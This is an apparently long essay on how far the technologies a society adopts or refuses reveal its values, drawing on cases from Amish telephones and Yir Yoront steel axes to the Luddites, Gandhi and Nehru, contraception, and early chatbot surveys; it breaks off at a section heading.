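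Japan today has very few guns in private hands, and commentators often attribute this to an old cultural dislike of them. Enomoto traces the country's gun law to the Allied occupation after the Second World War. In 1945 the occupying forces ordered the Japanese government to collect weapons from civilians. The government resisted at first and tried to exempt swords. By the end of March 1946, officials had confiscated nearly 400,000 rifles and 900,000 Japanese swords, though some people buried theirs. The disarmament is therefore no evidence of what the Japanese valued. The decision to keep strict controls after independence in 1952 is better evidence, because Japan's own legislature could have relaxed them.

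### How to read a refusal

Japan's villagers were not refusing guns, and their case shows why a supposed refusal needs to be confirmed before it is used as evidence of a society's values. People may lack a technology, as a village without telephones did in 1880, because they can't afford it, have never heard of it or have no use for it, rather than because they rejected it.

Refusing something easily available can be better evidence of people's values than using it. In a trap, almost everyone has a reason to use the product, whatever they think of it, while those who abstain are worse off for it. The experiment with students gives a rough idea of the difference. About 40 percent of TikTok users were glad to have it on campus, while about 83 percent of nonusers wanted it gone. For Instagram, the figures were 54 and 56 percent, so refusal was barely a better guide than use.

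A group's refusal can be even more informative, because the group can choose an option that none of its members has alone. In the game, an individual can pick only between −2 and −5, but a church that bans the device can take everyone back to 0. If the church knows what it is giving up and has held a discussion in which members could object, the ban is good evidence of what the group as a whole ranks highly. The Amish telephone rule meets these conditions fairly well. Amish businesses still lose customers because of it, and some advertise a half-hour window early in the morning as the best time to call, when the owner will be standing by the phone.

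But the enforcement that frees a group from a trap also makes it harder to tell what its members think. Amish people promise at baptism to follow their church's rules for life, and the church can excommunicate and shun those who break the promise. A farmer who keeps his phone in a shed may agree with the rule, or he may follow it to avoid losing his friends and relatives. An observer would find his reasons as hard to tell as those of a driver who buckled up in a 1974 car.

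When dissenters leave a group, the group can look more united than it was. Suppose 30 members of a congregation of 100 want phones, and 20 of them leave. The share of members who want phones then falls from 30 percent to 12.5 percent, though nobody has changed their mind. Something like this may have happened in Lancaster. According to the missionary website MAP Ministry, the Old Order Amish had not fully agreed about new gadgets before 1910, and the loss of the more progressive members helped unite the rest around stricter rules. What "the Amish" thought of the telephone therefore depends partly on whether the people who left are counted.

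Members who stay can also break the rules in private, which is easier with a small device. Peaceful Societies (2007) reported that more and more Amish people were using cell phones despite the bishops' strong disapproval, and that the bishops did not know who had one. In 2014 parents in the Lancaster settlement invited a businessman to warn their teenagers about phones with internet access. According to Nolt, many of the young people had cell phones, and so did a good number of the parents. The parents may have been hypocrites, or they may have sincerely wanted a rule they found hard to keep, like the American drivers who wanted to be wearing a seat belt in a crash but rarely fastened it.

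Members of some districts in Illinois, Indiana and Pennsylvania have since replaced their cell phones with wireless boxes that connect to an ordinary cordless handset and carry calls but not texts or video. Nolt points out that the boxes are also much harder to hide, so neighbors can more easily notice whether people follow the rule, though not whether they agree with it.

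## Why members of one society disagree about a new technology

An Amish farmer who wants a telephone in his kitchen may have different values from a neighbor who keeps one in the shed. But he may just have more customers who call, or doubt that a kitchen phone would harm his family. People often treat a quarrel over a technology as a clash of values when much of it comes from differences in circumstances or in beliefs about the technology's effects.

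Members of one society can disagree about a new technology because it affects their material interests or status differently, because they expect it to have different effects, or because they have different ideas of a good life. One way to tell these reasons apart is to ask what would settle the disagreement.

| Source of the disagreement | What would probably settle it |
|---|---|
| Material gains and losses | The winners pay the losers enough to make up for what they lose |
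| Status | The people who lost rank get it back |
| Expectations | Both sides come to believe the same forecast |
| Ideas of a good life | None of the above |

People disagree about values in the strict sense only when they rank the same outcomes differently, which happens only in disagreements about the good life. Suppose a machine saves a farmer money and eliminates a laborer's winter job. Both men want more money, and they would probably trade opinions if they traded places. Similarly, an old man who hates a device because it lets young people ignore him may, like the young people who love it, want not to have to defer to anybody.

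Differences in expectations are especially easy to mistake for differences in values. Suppose a new loom will either improve a weaver's life by 2 units or worsen it by 3, and p is the chance of the good outcome. The expected change is 2p − 3(1 − p), which is positive only if p is above 0.6. A merchant who puts p at 0.8 expects the weaver to gain 1 unit, while a weaver who puts it at 0.4 expects to lose 1. They disagree about the loom even though they value the outcomes identically. Two people who both put p at 0.7 could also disagree, if one counted the bad outcome as −6 because he thought losing an independent trade was a disaster in itself. Someone who knew only who supported the loom and who opposed it could not tell whether they differed in their expectations or their values.

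In *Human Problems in Technological Change*, a 1952 casebook about bringing modern farming, industry and medicine to places without them, the anthropologist Edward Spicer observed that people resist changes that seem to threaten their security, that they don't understand, or that others force on them. A person could resist for any of these reasons and still want much the same life as the person offering the change.

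Disputes over a new technology usually have several sources, and the people involved have an incentive to blur them. A laborer who calls a machine wicked may get a better hearing than one who says he needs the work, and an employer would rather talk about progress than about his wage bill. The high-wheeled bicycle divided riders from people who wanted it banned, but some of those opponents may just have been afraid of being run over.

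### Steel axes among the Yir Yoront

The Yir Yoront are an Aboriginal people of the Cape York Peninsula in northern Australia. In the early 1930s most of them still lived by hunting, fishing and gathering, about three days' walk from the nearest mission. In *Steel Axes for Stone Age Australians*, the anthropologist Lauriston Sharp (1952) described how an apparently harmless improvement in their tools upset relations among the Yir Yoront.

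Everyone used stone axes, but women used them most because they cut the firewood, and over a lifetime a woman might chop several tons of it. Yet only adult men made axes, and only men owned them. A man could say "my axe," while a woman or a child always said "your axe" or "his axe."

A woman who needed an axe borrowed one from her husband or, if she was unmarried or he was away, from her older brother or her father. A boy borrowed from his father or an older brother, never from his mother's brother, who might one day be his father-in-law. Sharp thought this constant borrowing reminded everyone that men ranked above women and the old above the young.

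Older men also controlled the supply of axe heads. Yir Yoront country had no suitable stone, so axe heads came from quarries four hundred miles to the south, and trading partners passed them north in exchange for spears tipped with stingray barbs. A Yir Yoront man gave a dozen spears for one axe head, while one spear was enough a hundred and fifty miles farther south.

The missionaries who settled on the Mitchell River in 1915 sold steel axes, let people earn them by working, and gave them away at Christmas parties to whoever came, including women and children. Older men tended to miss out because they remembered how harsh white men could be and kept away from the mission. An old man might own only a stone axe while his wives and sons had steel ones, and he might have to ask to borrow one from them, while women began to say "my" axe.

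Steel axes brought little material gain. They lasted longer than stone axes and did some jobs better, but people used them for little more than they had used the stone ones, and Sharp wrote that they spent any time they saved asleep. The changes in status were much larger. Women and younger men no longer had to ask older men for an axe, so the older men lost their monopoly and some of the deference that went with it. They also lost their advantage over trading partners who could now get steel for themselves. The great yearly ceremonies became less exciting for everyone because there was less trading to do. The new axes also harmed some women, since Sharp mentions that a man might now prostitute his wife to near strangers in return for axes.

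It hurt the old men to have to ask their wives for steel axes, though an outsider might see a clash between old men who valued tradition and young people who valued progress. According to Sharp, the old men might want to borrow the axes, so they can't have objected much to steel. *The Revolution of the Ax* describes a more extreme case in South America, where the Conibo of the Ucayali River threatened to kill a missionary if he went on handing out tools. They wanted the tools themselves and objected only to other people having them.

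There may have been disagreement about values too. Sharp wrote that everyone except small children accepted that axes belonged to men, but women and boys readily took their new freedom. They may have changed their minds about who should own axes. They may never have valued the rule, and followed it because they needed firewood. Or they may have still accepted it for stone axes but thought it didn't apply to steel ones. Taking an axe at a Christmas party is consistent with all three explanations.

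Sharp thought the steel axe also threatened people's beliefs. Each clan had its own totems, which were animals, objects and activities that myths connected with its ancestors. The stone axe belonged to the Sunlit Cloud Iguana clan, but white people's belongings went to a clan associated with ghosts. No myth settled which clan should have the steel axe. Sharp expected such puzzles to accumulate until people abandoned their beliefs altogether, along with most of their culture.

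That did not happen at Edward River, a settlement where some Yir Yoront lived with neighboring peoples whom Sharp had also studied. John Taylor, in *Goods and Gods*, reports that when he began fieldwork there in 1968, young and old could still recite their main totems, and that people had added Europeans to their myths. In one story, God takes back the guns, books and pencils he has lent the ancestors and leaves them their spears. Taylor also noticed that "men still owned the axes and women had to borrow them."

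Taylor thinks Sharp mistakenly treated the totems as a complete catalog of the world, in which any new object would leave a gap. The mistake was understandable, since Sharp had recorded more than 220 totems for a single clan. Taylor instead reads the totems as labels for events in myths, and thinks nobody needed a myth for everything. If a clan had no story for feral pigs, people assumed that somebody else did, probably a white man. He attributes the anxiety Sharp saw to a temporary worry about how to get European goods regularly. Taylor (1984), in *Of acts and axes*, adds that the people of the area repeatedly asked for a mission of their own, which they got in 1938.

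Taylor's evidence counts heavily against the collapse that Sharp predicted, but it doesn't show that Sharp was wrong about the 1930s. Most people at Edward River were not Yir Yoront, and some of what Sharp feared did happen, since the settlement held its last big initiation ceremony in 1946. The women's independence may have been real but lasted only while missionaries gave them axes directly.

An archaeologist who excavated Yir Yoront camps would find stone axe heads in the older layers and steel ones in the newer, and would correctly conclude that people preferred steel. Sharp thought that no Western goods were in greater demand than steel axes, except possibly tobacco. But this conclusion would leave out the older men, who wanted the axes and were worse off once they arrived, and the period when a woman could call an axe her own. The finds would also partly reflect the missionaries' values,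 because the missionaries kept out guns and liquor and encouraged goods they considered "improving." An archaeologist who didn't know this might take the absence of guns and liquor bottles as a sign that the Yir Yoront were peaceable and sober.

### The English machine-breakers

The Luddites took their name from an imaginary leader, Ned Ludd. They began smashing knitting frames around Nottingham in 1811, and the attacks spread to the wool trade in Yorkshire and the cotton trade in Lancashire before dying out in 1816.

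The Nottingham Luddites, whose name people now use for anyone who dislikes technology, were knitters who worked every day at frames whose basic design was more than two hundred years old. The ballad "General Ludd's Triumph" describes Ludd's wrath as "entirely confined to wide frames" and to employers who cut the old prices. Employers used wide frames to make broad pieces of fabric, which they cut up and sewed into cheap stockings that soon came apart. The knitters thought these stockings were ruining the trade's reputation. They also objected to employers who hired people who had not served a proper apprenticeship.

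The Yorkshire Luddites attacked newer machines, which did the work of skilled cloth finishers. In 1812 somebody writing in Ned Ludd's name told a manufacturer near Huddersfield to pull down his shearing frames. The writer promised to fight on until the House of Commons passed an act against "all Machinery hurtful to Commonality." Presumably the writer thought some machinery was harmless.

Manufacturers had been answering such complaints for years, often with predictions. In 1791 the cloth merchants of Leeds defended new finishing machines by arguing that earlier inventions had each alarmed workers at first, but had then increased trade and raised wages. The merchants and the finishers disagreed mostly about what the machines would do. The finishers had no objection to higher wages, but they did not believe the machines would raise theirs.

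Parliament's answer relied more on rights. In 1806 a Commons committee on the wool trade declared that every Briton had a birthright to use his capital as he saw fit, provided he did not infringe others' rights. In 1809 Parliament repealed the old laws regulating the trade, including a sixteenth-century ban on one of the finishing machines. In 1812 it made frame-breaking punishable by death, and the House of Lords rejected a bill the knitters had promoted to regulate their own trade.

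Here the two sides did differ in their values. Many workers believed that a trade owed a living to those who had served an apprenticeship in it, while the committee put the owner's freedom first. Even if they had agreed about everything a shearing frame would do, they could still have disagreed about whether to allow it. But it is hard to know how many machine-breakers cared about the principle and how many only needed the wages, since either motive would have led them to break the same frames.

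The farm laborers' riots that began in August 1830 make it easier to measure the effect of lost work. Laborers burned farms and broke machines in the name of an imaginary leader, Captain Swing, and there were more than 3,000 incidents in 45 counties. They attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830 alone. Threshing by hand, or beating grain loose from its husks, had provided up to half of a laborer's winter income. A horse-driven machine let one worker do the work of five.

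In *Rage against the Machines* (2020), Caprettini and Voth used newspaper advertisements and farm surveys to find threshing machines in use between 1800 and 1830, and matched them with the riots of 1830 to 1832 in 9,674 parishes. Unrest occurred in 26.1 percent of parishes with a recorded machine and in 13.6 percent of those without one.

Districts with more machines may have had more discontent for other reasons, so the two economists used differences in soil to test whether the machines caused the riots. Alesina and his coauthors used a similar approach in their study of the plow. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, and English farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay, so parishes with more clay had fewer machines. Clay was not noticeably related to poor relief, population density or unrest before 1830. But in the Swing years, riots were about half as common in parishes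 that were all clay as in those that had none. The most likely explanation is that the clay parishes had fewer machines.

With this method, the economists estimate that each additional machine led to more than six additional riots. That figure is hard to take literally as the effect of one machine, because each machine in the data probably stands for several others. The economists could find only a fraction of the machines that existed. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those parishes had published an advertisement that mentioned one.

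Caprettini and Voth's comparison of places with and without other work is the best evidence about the laborers' reasons. The association between machines and riots was only about a third as strong in the half of the parishes nearest to a manufacturing town as in the other half. It was also weaker where less common land had been taken into private ownership and more laborers could still keep a cow or some sheep. If laborers had rioted because they thought machine threshing was wrong in itself, living near a manufacturing town or keeping animals should have made little difference. These comparisons are only suggestive, since they don't use the soil method, and people near towns may have had different ideas as well as different jobs. But they fit a dispute over income much better than a dispute over what makes a good life.

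Matthew Yglesias (2026), in *Technological progress isn’t always good*, takes the usual modern view that the Luddites were wrong because productive machinery left everyone better off in the long run. He accepts that blocking a machine can benefit a person whose income it threatens, but denies that it can benefit society. A laborer in 1830 could have agreed with this and still burned the machine because he needed his wages to get through the winter.

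English manufacturers and Parliament, which most working men could not vote for, broadly valued cheap goods and efficiency above the security of skilled trades. The knitters and cloth finishers who disagreed lost the argument. Anyone who judged the English by their surviving textile mills would probably attribute the winners' view to the whole society, and anyone who judged the countryside by its threshing machines would similarly overlook the farm laborers. Wrecked machines would be misleading in a different way, because they suggest that the wreckers hated machinery, when many mainly wanted paid work.

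The absence of machines could also mislead an observer. *Rage Against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2017), an earlier version of the 2020 article, reported that the adoption of new technology and patenting slowed for decades in areas where riots had occurred, though the article's main text does not repeat this. If the finding is right, a district with few machines in 1850 may look as if everyone there preferred the old ways, when its farmers may have feared that somebody would burn their barns.

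### Gandhi and Nehru

Mohandas Gandhi and Jawaharlal Nehru worked together for decades to end British rule in India, but they disagreed about machinery. Neither depended on a loom or a cotton mill for his living, so it is easier to separate their disagreement from self-interest. Gandhi called machinery a great sin in *Hind Swaraj* (1909), his book on Indian self-rule, and the political theorist Anthony Parel places the book's basic thesis at the heart of their disagreement.

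The two men returned to the subject in October 1945, as independence approached. In *To Jawaharlal Nehru*, Gandhi (1945) wrote that he still stood by the system of government he had described in *Hind Swaraj*, and that if their difference was fundamental, the public ought to know about it. In a passage that Firstpost quotes, he said that Indians would sooner or later have to live "in villages in huts, not in palaces," and that each person must control the things needed to live.

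Nehru (1945), in *From Jawaharlal Nehru*, replied four days later that the question was not truth against untruth or nonviolence against violence. He did not see why a village should embody truth or nonviolence, since he thought that villages were usually backward and that narrow-minded people were more likely to be violent. He had read *Hind Swaraj* twenty or more years earlier and found it "completely unreal." He wanted everyone to have enough food, clothing, housing, education and sanitation as quickly as possible, and he did not believe India could be truly independent unless it was technically advanced.

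Much of the disagreement between Gandhi and Nehru was about what industry would do to India, not about what kind of country would be good. Both wanted a free and peaceful country in which nobody went hungry. Gandhi expected life in big cities to lead to violence and lies, while Nehru expected a country without modern industry to fall under foreign control. Gandhi's objection to labor-saving machines was also partly a forecast about jobs. In 1934 he wrote that mechanization was good where there were too few workers for the work and bad where there were too many, as in India.

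Gandhi and Nehru would have disagreed about industry even if both had been certain that it would give every Indian steady work and a comfortable income, with no more violence than village life. Nehru would then have had little reason to hesitate. Gandhi would still have objected, because he thought that people who get more only want more, and that self-rule includes limiting one's own wants. Unlike Nehru, he ranked a simple life, in which people make what they need by hand, above a richer one in which they depend on distant factories.

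Gandhi also inferred values from technology. In *Hind Swaraj* he claimed that earlier Indians had known how to invent machinery but decided against it because they knew it would enslave them and weaken their morals. He offered no record of such a decision. Like the story that Japan gave up the gun, his claim assumes that people who lacked a technology had refused it.

Each man made concessions to the other's view. Gandhi said in 1924 that he objected to the craze for machinery, not to machinery itself, and he made an exception for the sewing machine. In his October letter he could imagine railways, a postal service and telegraphs in the India he wanted. Nehru hoped that electric power would let industry spread out instead of gathering in a few large centers. After they talked in person, Gandhi wrote in a second letter, *To Jawaharlal Nehru* (November 13, 1945), that there was "not much difference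 in our outlook." He listed points on which he thought they agreed, including equal living conditions for villagers and townspeople. He was probably being generous, because he also concluded that society should consist of villages or other small groups able to supply their own vital needs, and Nehru never made that his government's goal.

Nehru became prime minister in 1947, and an assassin killed Gandhi in January 1948. Nehru's government built large dams, and its 1956 plan gave priority to heavy industry, including three big steelworks. A later observer whose only evidence was the dams and steelworks would conclude that Indians valued national strength and material plenty above the self-sufficient village. That would describe Nehru fairly well, but not Gandhi or however many villagers agreed with him. The observer might also miss the same government's spending on hand-spinning, because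 dams outlast homespun cloth.

We don't know whether most Indians would have chosen spinning wheels or steelworks, because nobody asked them. DNA India's *The critical moments in Jawaharlal Nehru's intellectual life* notes that Nehru expressed his doubts about *Hind Swaraj* privately. His party won the first general election, in 1951 and 1952, with about 45 percent of the vote, but its supporters may have voted for it because it had led the country to independence rather than because they wanted heavy industry.

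### Who was able to decide

The technology that prevails in a society reflects the choices of the people who were able to decide, which may or may not match what most members valued. Most Yir Yoront evidently did want steel axes, but the missionaries would probably have kept handing them out if only half of the people had wanted them. Knowing who could have stopped a technology therefore helps in judging what it shows about ordinary members' values. Older Yir Yoront men could only stay away from the mission, and English laborers could do little except break the law. Amish church members had more say because each had an equal vote on the rules, so what the Amish own is better evidence of what they want.

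But even a fair vote would not separate people's values from their economic interests. Suppose that 100 villagers vote on whether to allow a machine. Of the 55 in favor, 40 expect to make money from it and 15 think it would make for a better way of life even if nobody profited. Of the 45 against, 20 expect to lose work and 25 think the machine would make life worse even if nobody lost any. The machine wins by ten votes, but it loses by ten among the 40 villagers who voted on their idea of a good life. The vote also doesn't show what the other 60 would think of the machine if they had nothing to gain or lose.

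## How a technology changes the people who judge it

Villagers who vote on a machine judge it by values they formed before it arrived, but their grandchildren grow up with it, and it may influence the values they judge it by. People may therefore approve of a technology fifty years later partly because living with it has shaped their values.

In October 2025 the blogger algon33 argued in *the doomers were right* that people who warned about past changes mostly predicted the effects correctly. Critics warned that books would weaken people's memories, that coffee shops would destroy the social order, that machines would put textile workers out of work, and that television would ruin people's ability to read. People did come to value memorization less, revolutionaries did gather in coffee shops, and textile workers did lose their jobs. So algon33 questions the common argument that, because the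 world has thrived anyway, we should be wary of similar warnings today, including those about AI.

Some of these claims are better supported than others. It would be hard to show that television made people worse at reading difficult books, because much else changed at the same time, including how many people went to school. The critics also got details wrong. As algon33 admits, they predicted that coffee shops would destroy society when they should have predicted that the shops would produce rebels, and they may have underestimated the benefits.

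algon33 concedes that those benefits were large enough to make the changes worthwhile, but qualifies this with "in my view." People from earlier times might notice how rarely we recite poetry, sing together or let children roam alone, and conclude that we had lost too much.

### What readers replied

One reader objected that the essay chose its examples selectively. Critics also predicted that the Y2K computer bug would cause mass death and that legal gay marriage would lead to legal bestiality, and neither happened. To find out how reliable such warnings are, someone would have to collect them without regard to how they turned out. The objection is sound, but even a fair collection would be hard to score. Programmers fixed much of the Y2K bug because of the warnings, so a prediction that didn't come true may still have been a good one.

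Another reader pointed out that predicting moral decline is different from predicting a catastrophe. Nearly all the essay's examples are about decline, so we can learn little from them about how often warnings of catastrophe come true. The same reader thought critics often mistake a milestone in a trend for its cause. For instance, a country that legalizes gay marriage has usually been growing more tolerant for years.

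A third exchange bears most directly on whether hindsight can vindicate a technology. People could dislike a future society whose members, having different values, are happy with it. Or its members could dislike it too but be unable to escape it. Readers suggested nuclear weapons and social media as technologies that even people who grew up with them may hate. The students who would have paid to remove TikTok from their campus were in this kind of collective trap. Hindsight can reveal such a trap because later generations will complain about it. But they won't complain about a change that also changed their values, even if their ancestors would have thought it a disaster.

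### Contraception and shame

Economists have worked out in detail how a technology could change values in this way. Fernández-Villaverde, Greenwood and Guner (2014), in *From Shame to Game in One Hundred Years*, studied sex before marriage in the United States, where behavior changed well before opinion did:

| | 1900 | 1968 | 1983 | 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women who had premarital sex by age 19 | 6% | About 40% | 73% | 75% |
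| Women who thought premarital sex was not wrong, or only sometimes wrong | No data | 15% | 45% | No data |
| Yearly chance of pregnancy for a sexually active teenager | 72% | 54% | 37% | 28% |

The chance of pregnancy is an average over all methods of contraception, including using none. It fell partly because the methods improved and partly because the share of teenagers who used contraception doubled, from 40 to 80 percent. The pill made little difference because few teenagers took it.

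When sex was likely to lead to pregnancy, it could ruin an unmarried woman, and communities worked hard to make premarital sex shameful. Between 1710 and 1750, premarital sex accounted for 69 percent of all criminal cases in New Haven. Churches and local governments also had a financial motive, since they often paid to support the children. Some parishes in eighteenth-century Ireland employed women called lifters to secretly gather abandoned babies and leave them in a neighboring parish. One lifter, Elizabeth Hayland, moved 27 babies in a year, and seven died in her care.

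The economists built a mathematical model in which a teenage girl has sex if the pleasure she expects is greater than

f × (shame + damage to her prospects − reassurance from her peers)

Here f is the chance that a girl becomes pregnant during her teenage years. In the model, she feels shame only if she has a baby, so better contraception reduces the shame she can expect from having sex, even if her feelings about unmarried motherhood stay the same.

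Parents spend time and effort teaching their daughter to feel more shame because having a baby outside marriage would reduce her standard of living as an adult. The chance of pregnancy, f, affects their decision twice. Shame deters the daughter only to the extent that she expects to become pregnant, and deterring her helps only if she would have become pregnant. If nothing else changes, the benefit of a little more teaching is therefore proportional to f². The economists put f at 0.45 in 1900 and 0.20 in 2000, so f² fell from about 0.20 to 0.04, and the benefit fell by about four fifths.

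But as sex becomes safer, more girls may be close to undecided, so that a little shame changes more of their decisions. When the economists simulated the century, the two effects canceled out until the 1980s, and then parents' teaching dropped sharply. Someone who saw only the drop might think a moral revolution had happened without a cause, though contraception had been improving for decades.

In the simulation, the share of girls who have premarital sex rises from 26 to 64 percent. If parents had kept teaching as much shame as they did in 1900, the share would still have reached 53 percent. So in the model, the lower risk that the technology brought directly accounts for 27 of the 38 points, and the change in the values parents taught accounts for the other 11.

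The real figure for 1900 was 6 percent, so the simulation starts far too high. In an extended version, the church and the state also shame the parents of unmarried mothers. This lowers the starting figure to 17 percent, still nearly three times the real one. In this version, the church's efforts also decline as contraception improves. Real institutions did relax their rules. In 1968, for example, the US Supreme Court began to strike down laws that discriminated against children of unmarried parents, and in 1971 the German Protestant Church suggested that couples planning to marry could decide about sex for themselves.

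There is some direct evidence that shame affects behavior. Among American girls who had not yet had sex when surveyed in 1994, those who felt one standard deviation less shame about it were about 5 percentage points more likely to have started by 1996. The estimate adjusts for income, grades and other characteristics, but shame might still reflect something else about a girl or her family.

The simulation shows that contraception could have changed values in this way, but it doesn't prove that it did. Teenagers are more likely to use contraception if the adults around them are willing to discuss it, so changing values may have caused some of the fall in risk. The model also assumes that the women who approve of premarital sex are the ones who had it. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues themselves wonder why religious rules about sex faded so quickly when those about food did not.

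The order of events matters when inferring values from technology. The risk of pregnancy had been falling for decades by 1968, when only 15 percent of women had a permissive attitude. An observer in the 1980s, seeing both widespread contraception and permissive attitudes, might instead conclude that Americans had adopted contraception because they valued sexual freedom. A critic in 1900 who warned that better contraception would lead to more premarital sex, less shame and more births outside marriage would have been right about all three, but many of the critic's great-grandchildren would be glad that there was less shame.

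### Rethinking a value and giving up a wish

In the contraception model, parents respond to a risk and their daughters absorb the resulting values. People can also think their values through when a technology puts them in an unfamiliar situation. Van de Poel and Kudina (2022), in *Understanding Technology-Induced Value Change*, describe this process using ideas from the American philosopher John Dewey. They treat values as tools for evaluating situations. People bring these tools from earlier experience and partly share them. A new technology can create what Dewey called an indeterminate situation, in which something feels wrong but nobody can yet say what the problem is. People try the values they already have, and if those don't help, they reinterpret them or develop new ones.

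When Google introduced Google Glass, glasses with a camera, in 2013, it promised wearers control over their own data. This didn't help the people around them, who couldn't tell whether a wearer on a date or in a locker room was filming. Those people began to think of privacy in other ways, such as the ordinary courtesy of not watching strangers too closely.

In what van de Poel and Kudina call value dynamism, people reinterpret a value for one case only. In value adaptation, the new interpretation spreads to other cases. In value emergence, people develop a value that is not a version of an older one. Their example is sustainability, a term that dates from 1713, when it was used about German forests. They argue that sustainability became a worldwide standard only after people had faced many environmental disasters.

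It can be hard to tell how much a value has changed. In 2014 Europeans gained a "right to be forgotten" online, after cases such as that of a teacher who lost a job over an old Facebook photo with alcohol bottles. Van de Poel and Kudina count this as value adaptation, but they acknowledge that a 1974 British law already allowed some old criminal convictions to be ignored. The internet may have given people a new reason to insist on something they already valued.

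On this account, technology prompts people to rethink their values but doesn't determine what they conclude, and they may disagree. *A Pluralistic Model of Technology-Driven Value Change* describes how such change can polarize a society, so that its members have to reconcile incompatible sets of values.

This process sounds like learning, but unease can also fade because people get used to a technology. Van de Poel and Kudina mention glass office doors, which lead employees to expect transparency and to value privacy less. An employee who no longer minds the glass may have discovered that privacy at work was never very important to her, or she may have stopped wanting something she couldn't have.

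The philosopher Jon Elster called the second process adaptive preference formation in *Sour Grapes* (1983). The title refers to the fable of a fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. In Elster's account, people adjust their preferences to their circumstances without noticing. He distinguished this from character planning, in which people deliberately train themselves to want less, as Gandhi recommended.

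Elster used the fox to criticize the idea that a good society is one that satisfies the wants people happen to have. By that measure, keeping the grapes from the fox does him no harm, because he doesn't want them. But the only reason he doesn't want them is that he expects not to get them, so his indifference isn't a fair reason to keep them from him.

Someone who grew up surrounded by cars can't choose to live in a world without them, and may never have wanted to because it was never an option. But a critic's preferences can also be shaped by the options available. A villager in 1800 may have praised staying in one place because he couldn't afford to go anywhere. The values people had before a technology arrived also came from their circumstances, so we can't treat them as a neutral standard for judging the technology.

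### What later approval proves

According to the argument from hindsight, critics who said a technology would make life worse were wrong, because the people who live with it think it made life better, and today's critics are therefore probably wrong as well.

Later approval is evidence that a technology is good only if people are less likely to approve of a bad one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all controversial technologies are good by some standard that doesn't depend on later approval, and that later generations approve of 90 percent of the good ones. If they approve of only 20 percent of the bad ones, their approval raises the probability that a technology is good from 50 percent to 82 percent. But if growing up with these technologies leads them to approve of 70 percent of the bad ones, their approval raises it only to 56 percent.

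In that second case, disapproval is more informative than approval. If people grow up with a technology and still dislike it, the probability that it is good falls to 0.25. A generation that wants to be rid of social media is therefore stronger evidence against it than a contented generation would be for it.

Later approval isn't enough to justify a change. If it were, any change that won everyone over would count as a success. One of the essay's readers imagined that all humans 500,000 years from now agree that slavery is fine. Their agreement wouldn't give us a reason to think slavery is fine, particularly if we knew that their way of life had taught them to believe it.

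The argument also tends to rely on biased examples. People who say that critics are always wrong think of books and looms, which are still in use, and forget about lead paint. They also can't ask the people who lost the most. The Yorkshire cloth finishers had no successors in their trade who could say whether cheaper cloth was worth it.

None of this shows that the critics were right. Most of us think past changes in morality were largely for the better, which suggests we should trust future ones, yet we would be horrified by a future that had abandoned everything we hold dear. History alone can't resolve this conflict, because any generation will tend to see the changes that led to its own values as progress.

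### Learning or getting used to it

People's values can also change because they have learned something, and then their approval is much better evidence. One sign of learning is that the old value depended on a fact that has changed or that people had got wrong. If parents taught their daughters shame mainly because pregnancy could ruin them, they had a good reason to relax when the risk fell, and they still wanted what was best for their daughters. But this doesn't apply to people who thought chastity was good in itself, because no fact about contraception shows that they were mistaken. Nor does it apply to the daughters of the relaxed parents, who felt less shame because they were brought up that way.

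In the contraception model, no one changes their mind, not even people who remember the old world, and attitudes shift only because new generations replace old ones. But the survey found that 45 percent of women had a permissive attitude in 1983, which is probably more than replacement alone would produce. Suppose a third of the women in 1983 had grown up since 1968, and 15 percent of the rest still had a permissive attitude. Even if all the younger women had been permissive, the total would have been only 43 percent, so some older women had probably changed their minds. This fits with learning, since they could compare the two periods, but they may also have been going along with everyone else.

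Elster suggested looking at what happens when the old option comes back. A fox who has tasted the grapes and disliked them will leave them alone when somebody lowers the branch, while a fox who only told himself they were sour will probably eat them. Researchers can try this test with an app by paying people to give it up for a month. The test is much harder to run with cars, because nobody can bring back the cities that existed before them.

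We could also ask whether people would keep a value if they understood how they came to have it. Some philosophers defend many adaptive preferences on roughly these grounds, arguing that a preference can be rational and worth pursuing if the person approves of it on reflection. A woman who learns that her relaxed attitude to sex owes a lot to the condom may well decide that it is sensible anyway. But she has to use her present values to decide this, and a woman from 1900 could have defended her sense of shame in the same way.

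A less demanding check is whether people can accurately say what was lost. The essayist prefers a world with books but can still name the poems that people no longer know by heart. Someone who insists that nothing was lost is probably not in a position to weigh the change. But a person can describe a loss accurately without feeling how much it mattered to those who suffered it.

These tests can disagree, and none of them is decisive. For contraception, the fall in risk and the older women's change of mind both suggest that much of the new attitude came from learning. The evidence is much weaker for any technology so widespread that nobody can compare life with and without it.

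### The first farmers

The Neolithic Revolution, when foragers took up farming, began roughly twelve thousand years ago, so nobody alive today can compare farming with the way of life it replaced across most of the world. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, doubts that people started farming because they had become less egalitarian, more favorable to slavery or more attached to living in one place. Their values did change, but to a significant degree the changes followed from new technology and economic conditions.

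Like Ian Morris, Garfinkel thinks that the available technology affects which kinds of society arise and last. He guesses that the average society of AD 1000 would have differed less than half as much from that of 10,000 BC if technology and the economy had stayed the same. He calls this an intuitive judgment, and it would be hard to turn into a measurement.

Another participant in the discussion objected that vegetarianism has been far more common in India than in China for centuries, even compared with southern China, where the climate and crops are more like India's. Garfinkel agreed that such differences matter and can persist. Europe, for example, has been mostly Christian and the Middle East mostly Muslim for more than a thousand years. He claimed only that technology and economics matter more over very long periods, and added that chance might become more important if competition between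 societies weakened.

Garfinkel also distinguished whether an outcome is worse from whether people had less freedom to choose it. He thought the effects of AI could be much worse by our values than the effects of the Neolithic Revolution were by the foragers' values. But that wouldn't mean we have less freedom to choose than the foragers had. They may have had very little, since farming spread over many generations and no band of foragers could have foreseen kings or tax collectors, or decided together whether to accept them.

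Whether people like what they get doesn't show whether they chose it. A farmer in AD 1000 who was glad to live in a village with a church and a lord might have been right to prefer it to a forager's camp, but his approval would not show that any forager had wanted such a village or could have prevented it.

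## What AI use, AI surveys and AI models show

Pollsters can ask people about chatbots while nearly every adult still remembers life without them, whereas nobody could ask the last foragers what they thought of farming. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. The company reported 100 million weekly users a year later and more than 1.2 billion by the autumn of 2026, according to *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家 that draws on a Bloomberg report.

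Surveys in the United States suggest that widespread use of AI does not mean the public approves of it. About half of American adults use chatbots, but adults who expect AI to be bad for society outnumber those who expect it to be good by more than two to one.

### What the usage figures count

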